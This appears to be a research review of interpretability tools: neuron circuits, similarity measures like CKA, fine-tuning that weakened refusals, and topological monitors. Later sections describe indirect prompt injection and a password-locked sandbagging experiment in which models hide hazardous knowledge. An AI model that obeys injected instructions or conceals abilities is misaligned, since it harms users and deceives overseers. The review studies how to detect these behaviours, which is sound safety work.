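In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task in which it has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting second noun, and for each pattern they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

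To find the important units, they multiplied the change in each unit's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the effect of a small change in that unit on the model's choice of verb. They then kept the highest-scoring units and replaced all others with their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

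If the full model preferred the right verb by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness would be 0.95. The opposite test averages the circuit itself and checks that the preference disappears.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests, roughly the same number as with sparse autoencoder features. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output, even though that output is the neuron activations multiplied by a matrix. This is the most direct evidence that the privileged axes are useful. Neurons had trailed autoencoder features until Arora and colleagues adopted a method for scoring units that estimates their effects more accurately.

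They also asked an instruction-trained version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The groups are clean partly because Arora and colleagues picked the neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

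In October 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, made the broader claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several meanings (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. When Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

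For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but so may the definition of a job. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow offshoots, as when a detector for "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Counting these as separate meanings would lower the percentage, and Cammarata says that the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch.

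Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, the experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since knowing the rough topic would often be enough. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

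The sparsity figure depends on which neurons one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. Inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on extra loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The circuit of 200 neurons is much smaller because it only has to preserve one grammatical choice, not predictions on general text.

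The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A safety team would care most about these inputs, and a description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail on them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

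The researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output from one layer to another, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

The 1% figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap counted sampled cases, not neurons, and judged each case by what the neuron wrote. By that standard, the "John" neuron adds a single concept, although someone who judged it by what makes it fire could count two functions. The 1% figure also relies on the J-lens, a method that translates vectors inside the model into words by averaging their effects on later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add enough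 noise to corrupt this average, so the lens may miss part of what a neuron writes.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a conflicting result for AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that uses ReLU. AlexNet's principal components were easier to interpret than its neurons and captured more of what the network does. A privileged basis is therefore not enough to make neurons the best units. The two results might differ because AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits for cleaner neurons. Testing this would require running the same comparison on a current language model.

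### Does the architecture force concepts to be linear?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a reason to expect readable directions whether or not neurons are good units. In a transformer, layers add to a common residual stream, attention heads and the output layer read it through matrices, all token positions use the same weights, and the final token scores are a linear function of the last activation. They conclude from these properties that any concept read through such a matrix must occupy the same subspace in every context.

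These properties are accurate up to the rescaling in the normalization layers. However, the theorem covers only concepts that are linearly decodable, which means that for some vector w the dot product w · h depends only on the concept's value, whatever the context. This definition already contains much of the conclusion, since it directly implies that a common reading direction exists. The harder question is whether a given concept is linearly decodable, and the four properties don't answer it.

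The corners of a square show how a model could use a concept that no linear probe can read. Let the concept be present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at the other two corners. Two neurons in the next MLP block can compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. After this step the concept is linearly readable, but before it the model had the information in a form that a linear probe would miss.

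The theorem also doesn't identify a unique direction for steering. The proof splits each activation h into a part that carries the concept and a remainder for which w gives a reading of 0. If w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 5), the part that carries the concept could be (3, 0) or (3, 2), since w gives a reading of 3 for both. One could choose (3, 0) because its remainder, (0, 5), is perpendicular to w, but angles depend on the coordinates.

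Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the output layer by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. A model therefore doesn't need to represent information linearly if a nonlinear layer processes it next. The same is true inside an ordinary transformer, because most layers feed MLP blocks as well as attention heads.

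Another prediction is that the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the concept, and so aligns with activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, activations aligned more strongly with the right class than with the wrong ones in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. When these directions were used as a classifier without further training, the best single head picked the right country out of five 83% of the time.

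The same method reached 84% accuracy on six classes of animal in Llama 3 8B but only 25% in GPT-2 Small. Guessing would give 17%. Both models have the four properties, so the architecture alone can't explain the success. GPT-2 Small also did poorly when it had to answer in text, which suggests that a model must learn a concept before a direction for it appears.

### Choosing a tool for each part of the model

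The evidence for superposition and the evidence for neurons as natural coordinates conflict less if they concern different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects compression in the residual stream but not among neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The sizes in Llama 3.1 8B fit this view. Each of its 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron served only one function, their output vectors could not all be orthogonal.

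Researchers therefore have good reason to learn directions in the residual stream from data, using a sparse autoencoder or a probe. The architectural argument supports using probes for information that the output layer or an attention head reads linearly, but information may still be present when a linear probe fails to find it. Comparing directions by cosine also requires choosing an inner product.

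Inside an MLP block, the neurons are sensible coordinates to start with. They leave no reconstruction error, and developers can compare them one by one before and after further training. CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show whether each neuron still has the same function.

In experiments on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they did better than keyword search. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A trained probe is therefore still the better choice for detecting a behaviour when a team already has good labels for it, and neurons are most useful when the team has none.

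## Do two models, or one model before and after training, represent things alike?

Two separately trained models have no coordinates in common, as McCann showed by comparing transformers, and their layers may also differ in width. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's would therefore be meaningless. Similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs.

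### From two sets of activations to one score

A researcher runs n inputs through both models and saves one activation per input from one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the activation. The researcher then subtracts its average from every column, which centres both clouds on the origin. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

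where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator compares every column of X with every column of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be computed from pairs of inputs: write down the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and add up the results. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

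Suppose each activation is one number in model A and two numbers in model B, and we run both models on the same four sentences. The activations below are invented and already centred.

| Sentence about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | (2, 1) |
| France | 1 | (2, −1) |
| Eggs | −1 | (−2, 1) |
| Flour | −1 | (−2, −1) |

Here ‖YᵀX‖² is 64, ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is about 16.5, so CKA is 0.97. Yet a probe on model B could easily distinguish Germany from France, while no probe on model A could, because model A gives them the same activation. This barely lowers CKA because the difference between countries and cooking accounts for most of the variance in model B.

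Other measures compare different properties of the same two matrices. The average canonical correlation is 1 in this example, because the first coordinate of model B reproduces model A up to scale. Procrustes distance rescales both clouds of points to the same total size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared distances that remain. Here it is 0.21, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the k inputs closest to each input in each model and takes the share of entries that appear on both lists. With k = 1, Germany and France are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, as are eggs and flour, so the overlap is 1.

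Kornblith and colleagues trained copies of the same network from different random starting weights and found that CKA matched corresponding layers across the copies, while canonical correlation did not. This result helped make CKA popular. They also found that early layers learn similar representations from different datasets, but later layers do not.

### How far do the measures disagree?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks. It uses six tests where there is an independent reason to expect a particular answer. Two tests check whether models with more similar accuracy or predictions also get higher similarity scores. Three use groups of models trained differently, for example on random labels or on data with a shortcut that gives away the label, and check whether models from the same group score as more similar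 than models from different groups. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

The table shows four of the measures on BERT, an older language model, and ResNet18, an image network. For random labels and shortcuts, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. For layer order, the number is a rank correlation between the similarity of two layers and their closeness in the network.

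| Measure | Random labels: BERT / ResNet18 | Shortcuts: BERT / ResNet18 | Layer order: BERT / ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| Canonical correlation (weighted) | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Small choices in how a measure is computed also affect its score. Procrustes without rescaling to equal size scored 0.86 on random labels in BERT, while the version in the table scored 0.49.

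The shortcut test is the closest to a safety audit because it checks whether two models have learned to rely on different features. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on it for BERT, so a high similarity score between two language models is weak evidence that they rely on the same features.

### Are all models converging on one representation?

The best-known claim based on these measures comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a common statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image models by nearest-neighbour overlap and found that models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were. They also ran Wikipedia pictures through image models and the captions through language models. The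 better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures.

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different models to represent things alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. They also acknowledged that models that learn from different senses may never match completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

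*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the trend came from the measures. Linear CKA is above zero even for unrelated clouds. If both clouds are independent random numbers, with d numbers per activation and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d / (n + d). With 4,096 numbers and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width. The overlap expected by chance between sets of k nearest neighbours is k / (n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

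Choosing the best match among many layers adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, so the best match will look good partly by chance.

To correct both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one picture was paired with the other model's activation for an unrelated caption. They repeated the whole analysis on many such shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and took a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

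(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if this is negative. With a threshold of 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. The correction reduced the correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Better models thus increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. The distances between neighbours don't match either. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached a similar result by counting neighbour agreement only when distances or cosine similarities also matched closely. At a tolerance of 0.01, agreement fell to about 5%.

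In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) seem to find the opposite, that language models agree strongly overall but weakly among neighbouring sentences. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 when each sentence was compared only with the nearest 0.5% of the others.

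The two results are compatible. Two models can both place ten sentences about football near each other but differ in which two they place closest. Gröger and colleagues also asked whether agreement grows as models improve, which is separate from how strong it is at any one time. Part of the drop to 0.10 may be statistical, because nearby pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

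Wu and Khosla also tested what the overall agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and the other altered ones, then measured how much the correlation dropped.

| Change to one model's sentences | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation changed ("Nobody is riding" to "A person is riding") | 0.43 | 0.18 |

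Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. This is a serious limitation for a safety team, because a model that confuses the two roles could still look similar to one that doesn't. The main analysis averaged the activations over all tokens of a sentence, which may have hidden some of the difference. The correlation was still 0.31 when both models read lists of invented words, so some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning.

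Even perfect agreement between two models would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates this objection with the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an internal state occurs when a network sees a horse and also when it sees a cow at dusk, the state might stand for "horse", with some mistakes, or for "horse or cow at dusk". Two networks could agree perfectly under either reading, so measuring which states occur together can't show which reading is right. The paper suggests studying what a network uses the state for.

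### Do similar models reason alike?

If models converge because they represent reality correctly, their representations should be most similar on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared similarity with performance for 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They measured similarity by averaging linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

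| First condition | Second condition | CKA in first | CKA in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (0–4 models correct) | Easy problems (10–14 correct) | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics | Easy mathematics | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Two models give different answers | Two models give the same answer | 0.951 | 0.906 |
| Layers before the decision | Layers after the decision | 0.875 | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | Trained models | 0.864 | 0.612 |

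The models were more similar on the problems that most of them got wrong, except in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a hard problem, which makes the activations less specific to each model. They argue that only a few methods work in mathematics, so successful models have to resemble each other. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, so both need separate tests.

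The absolute CKA scores are hard to interpret because CKA has a high chance level when there are far fewer examples than activation dimensions. Here the hard and easy groups have 201 and 224 problems, and the activations have thousands of dimensions. Neighbour overlap has a much smaller bias and also scores hard problems higher, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 for easy ones, so the difference between the groups is more credible than the absolute scores.

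Usama and Chang place the decision at the first layer where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The drop after the decision is less certain, because in a separate comparison they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Two randomly initialized transformers get a high CKA score because they process the same inputs through the same kind of architecture. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, because the two sets of activations really are related, even though neither model has learned anything. A claim that training made two models similar therefore also needs a comparison with untrained models.

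Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 5.5% of answers on problems that at least ten models had solved. These tests show that models with similar representations can give different answers. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because none of them examines the steps a model took to reach its answer.

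### Same concepts, different packing

A low score is also ambiguous, because under superposition two networks may store the same concepts but overlap them differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts with measures that match individual neurons. If a neuron in one network represents a single concept, and its best match in the other network mixes that concept equally with two other independent concepts, the two neurons have a correlation of only 1/√3, about 0.58.

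Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 concepts in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, starting from different random weights. Both networks in a pair learned some of the same concepts but arranged them differently across their neurons. With 16 or 32 neurons, similarity rose sharply when the researchers compared sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. With 8 neurons it fell, perhaps because the two networks had learned few concepts in common.

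A rotation alone could lower a score based on matching neurons, but it can't lower CKA. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that packing affects linear CKA as well. Suppose the concepts vary independently and equally, and write the direction for each concept as a column of a matrix A. With many inputs, CKA depends only on the dot products between these directions, which form the matrix G = AᵀA:

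CKA ≈ sum(G₁ × G₂) / (‖G₁‖ × ‖G₂‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Three small networks show what can go wrong.

| Network | Direction for a | Direction for b | Direction for c | CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | none | 0.89 |

Networks 1 and 2 store the same three concepts, but network 1 uses opposite directions for a and b, while network 2 uses opposite directions for a and c. Network 3 doesn't store c, yet it gets a higher score than network 2. In simulations with many more concepts, Liu and colleagues also found that pairs of networks with only some concepts in common could score higher than pairs that stored identical concepts but packed them more tightly.

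For two random packings of n concepts into m dimensions, the expected score is about m / (m + n), which is only 0.09 when there are ten times as many concepts as dimensions. This is close to a worst case, because real networks may arrange concepts in similar ways. The formula also suggests another explanation for the trend that Huh and colleagues found. Larger models have more dimensions, so they may look more alike simply because they pack their concepts less tightly.

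Liu and colleagues looked for the effect in two families of image models, DINO and CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each pair of models with a shared dictionary, so that each feature has one direction in each model. In most cases, one model's features predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. But the features were trained to reconstruct the other model's activations, and there were twice as many features as raw activation values. The improvement is consistent with superposition, but this method would give the features some advantage even without it.

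### What did fine-tuning change?

A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its original than with an unrelated model. Fine-tuning starts from the original's weights, so the two models' coordinates usually still correspond, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense. Developers auditing the fine-tuned model can therefore use both coordinate-free and direction-based tools on the same question.

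Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The data contained nothing harmful, but after training the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

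To find where the damage was, they compared each layer before and after fine-tuning, once on harmful requests and once on harmless ones. CKA distance is 1 minus CKA, and they computed the ratio

r = CKA distance on harmful requests / CKA distance on harmless requests

If CKA between the two versions were 0.90 on harmful requests and 0.95 on harmless ones, r would be (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.95) = 2. The division removes change that affects all requests alike, such as a new answer format.

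| Model | Layers | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 20–26 | Peak of 2.27 at layer 23 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 1.25 to 1.50 |
| 7B | 21–27 | 0.70 to 0.91 |

In early layers both distances were close to zero, so their ratio is unreliable there. Anyone repeating the test should use the same number of requests of each kind, because the number of inputs affects CKA.

The ratio shows where fine-tuning affected harmful requests most, but not how. It would be the same whether the model had become more willing to help with a crime or more inclined to refuse. CKA also misses any change that adds the same vector to every activation. It subtracts the average activation first, so the score for that layer stays at exactly 1. Steering makes this kind of change, and it can alter a model's behaviour considerably.

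For the direction-based comparison, Zhu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests and ran the original model on two versions of each, one with a refusal and one with the start of a helpful answer. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gave a safety direction s for each layer. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activation h for each harmful request along it:

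shift = (h after − h before) · s

A negative shift is a move towards compliance. In the 7B model, the shift was negative in every layer from 15 to 19 and averaged −7.08. The part of this shift common to all harmful requests cannot affect the CKA distance on those requests. In the 3B model, the shifts were large but differed in sign across layers and averaged almost zero. In both models, requests that moved further from refusal tended to get more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model.

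After fine-tuning, one probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. The accuracy of a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, dropped to that of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on this. The claim that they no longer act on it is too strong, because most harmful requests still didn't get a harmful answer. The second probe's result shows only that a linear classifier could no longer predict which requests the model would refuse.

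Zhu and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared shift along the safety direction, averaged over the layers where r had peaked. CKA had narrowed down the layers but could not supply the direction that the penalty required. In the 7B model, the penalty reduced the harmful share to 11.3%. In the 3B model it failed at first because later layers still shifted. Extending it to all 14 neighbouring layers with r above 1 reduced the share to 10.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ended up 2 to 4 percentage points below those of the original models.

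This is a promising way to combine the tools, but the evidence comes from two small models of one family. The loss of safety without a loss of reasoning ability did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B, in similar-sized models from Google and Mistral, or in the 3B model with a different mathematics dataset. A safety team would also need to know how often r peaks when fine-tuning has done no damage. Both comparisons depend on having the right requests, so neither would detect a secret trigger phrase installed by fine-tuning unless the test set included it.

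The safety direction measures only the change that someone thought to look for. A common dictionary, like the one Liu and colleagues trained on pairs of image models, can also reveal changes that no one anticipated. If a safety team trains one on a model before and after fine-tuning, a feature whose vector is long in the new version and close to zero in the old one may be something that fine-tuning added. The team can then read the inputs on which the feature is strongest to guess what it represents. Liu and colleagues caution, however, that sparse autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features, so the team should check that the feature reappears when it retrains the dictionary.

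## Does the shape of a representation reveal a manipulated input?

The fine-tuning experiments changed the model and kept the inputs the same. A safety team can instead run one model on two sets of inputs, such as ordinary web pages and web pages containing an attacker's hidden instructions. If attacks rearrange the activations in a consistent way, a coordinate-free tool could detect this without anyone first finding a direction for "attack". *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with persistent homology and reported perfect accuracy at telling the two kinds of input apart. The value of that result depends on what its barcodes measure and how many inputs each barcode needs.

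### Building a barcode

As in the example with three sentences, the software raises a distance threshold from zero and joins any two points within it. To track loops, it also fills in each triangle once its three sides are present. Mathematicians call this growing structure the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Each cluster gets a 0-bar, which ends (its "death") when the cluster merges with another. Each loop gets a 1-bar, which runs from the threshold where the loop closes (its "birth") to the one where triangles have filled it.

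Clouds A and B are invented examples with eight points each. Cloud A consists of two squares with sides of length 1, and their nearest corners are 4.24 apart. Cloud B is a ring of evenly spaced points, each 2 away from its neighbours.

In cloud A, the corners of each square join at threshold 1, so six 0-bars end and two loops open. At 1.41 the diagonals appear and triangles fill both squares, closing the loops. At 4.24 the squares join and a seventh 0-bar ends, leaving one that never ends. In cloud B, nothing changes until threshold 2, when seven 0-bars end and one loop opens. That loop lasts until 4.83, when points three steps apart on the ring join and triangles reach across the middle.

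| Statistic | Cloud A (two squares) | Cloud B (one ring) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean death of 0-bars | 1.46 | 2 |
| Number of 1-bars | 2 | 1 |
| Mean birth of 1-bars | 1 | 2 |
| Mean length of 1-bars | 0.41 | 2.83 |
| Entropy of 1-bars | 0.69 | 0 |

Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each bar's share of the total length. It is high when there are many bars of similar length. Cloud B has fewer, larger structures than cloud A, and Fay and colleagues found this same change in activations under attack. They call it topological compression, although points in the compressed cloud are typically further from their neighbours.

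### Barcodes under attack

Their main experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf. They used more than 62,000 examples, each pairing a user's request with a retrieved text. In the "poisoned" examples, the text contains an injected task. They studied six models from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

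At each of five layers, Fay and colleagues took the activation at the last token. They drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from the clean examples and 64 from the poisoned ones, computed a barcode for each subsample, and reduced each barcode to 41 numbers. Thirty-five are summaries, such as the mean, median and maximum, of five quantities: the deaths of 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of 1-bars. The other six are the number, total length and entropy of the 0-bars and of the 1-bars.

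In all six models, the mean death of 0-bars was higher under attack and loops generally lasted longer. Five of the models also had fewer loops under attack, but Llama 3 70B showed no consistent change in the number. In the last layer, however, Phi-3-mini had more loops under attack, and Mixtral's loops didn't last as long. In layer 16 of Mistral 7B, clean subsamples had about 155 more loops than poisoned ones on average.

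A second experiment imitated sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity correctly only if the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3, the locked state (no password) had fewer loops, and they formed later, at all five layers examined. In Mistral, loops in the locked state formed later at layers 1 and 8 but earlier at layers 16, 24 and 32.

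The paper's conclusion that the same signature appears across both attacks and all layers is therefore too strong. A classifier could still separate Mistral's two states perfectly, but it had to learn different rules in different layers. The two sets of prompts also differ in the password. Running both sets of prompts through the original model would show how much of the effect comes from the password and how much from hiding an ability.

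### Whole batches and single prompts

For prompt injection in Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues compared a classifier trained on barcode statistics with linear classifiers trained on the activations. The "compressed" column shows results for logistic regression on activations that an autoencoder reduced to 128 numbers each.

| Layer | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, compressed | Barcode statistics |
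|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 74.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 62.3% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is for a much easier task than the others. The barcode classifier labels a set of 4,096 activations that are either all clean or all poisoned, while the linear classifiers label a single activation as clean or poisoned.

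Suppose a normally distributed measurement of an activation is 0.1 standard deviations higher under attack. The best threshold for judging a single prompt would be right 52% of the time. An average over 4,096 independent prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, and the best threshold would be right 99.9% of the time. A method can therefore score perfectly on batches and still be barely better than chance on single prompts.

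The subsamples also overlap. For each condition, 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations make 262,144 draws from roughly 62,000 examples, so the average activation appears in more than four subsamples. Splitting the subsamples into training and test sets can therefore put the same prompt in both. In a follow-up, the same group found that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent greatly inflates statistical significance (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*). They therefore averaged the subsamples before testing for significance.

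Fay and colleagues also got perfect classification in layers 16 and 32 of Mistral with subsamples of only 100 activations. But a live monitor would rarely receive a batch made up entirely of attacks. If one prompt in a batch of 100 were an attack, and its 0-bar were twice as long as each of the others, the mean death would rise by only 1%.

Fay and colleagues describe the barcodes as complementary to linear methods and say their real interest is explaining how the two sets of activations differ. The result is more useful for that than for detection, since the table gives no reason to replace a linear classifier that was already nearly perfect on single activations from layer 8 onwards.

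### How much of the signal is spread?

The mean death of 0-bars was among the most influential statistics in the classifiers. The finite 0-bars have the same lengths as the links of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. In cloud A, this tree has six links of length 1 and one of length 4.24. Doubling all distances doubles the mean death without changing the shape, so the statistic largely measures how spread out the points are.

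A fair baseline would give a classifier the average distance between points, or their total variance, for the same subsamples. The accuracy table doesn't include one. Poisoned activations might be more spread out simply because the injected tasks come from several benchmarks, which may make the poisoned inputs more varied. Adding equally varied but harmless instructions to the clean texts would test this.

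Most of the loops found in a representation can be noise. Malhotra and colleagues generated random Gaussian points, matched to their activations in number and dimension, and found about 238 loops. The entropy of the 0-bars was about 5.07, the maximum for their subsamples of 160 points (ln 159), so all the 0-bars had nearly the same length. Distances between random points in thousands of dimensions are almost equal, so small differences determine which loops form and when.

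Malhotra and colleagues have some evidence that barcodes capture more than the spread of the activations. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both, and measured how fast the activations changed during training. The total variance, the average distance and the centre of the cloud changed quickly at first and then settled, while the barcodes of loops kept changing for longer. A similar comparison for attacks would be more useful for monitoring, because this one covers only fine-tuning.

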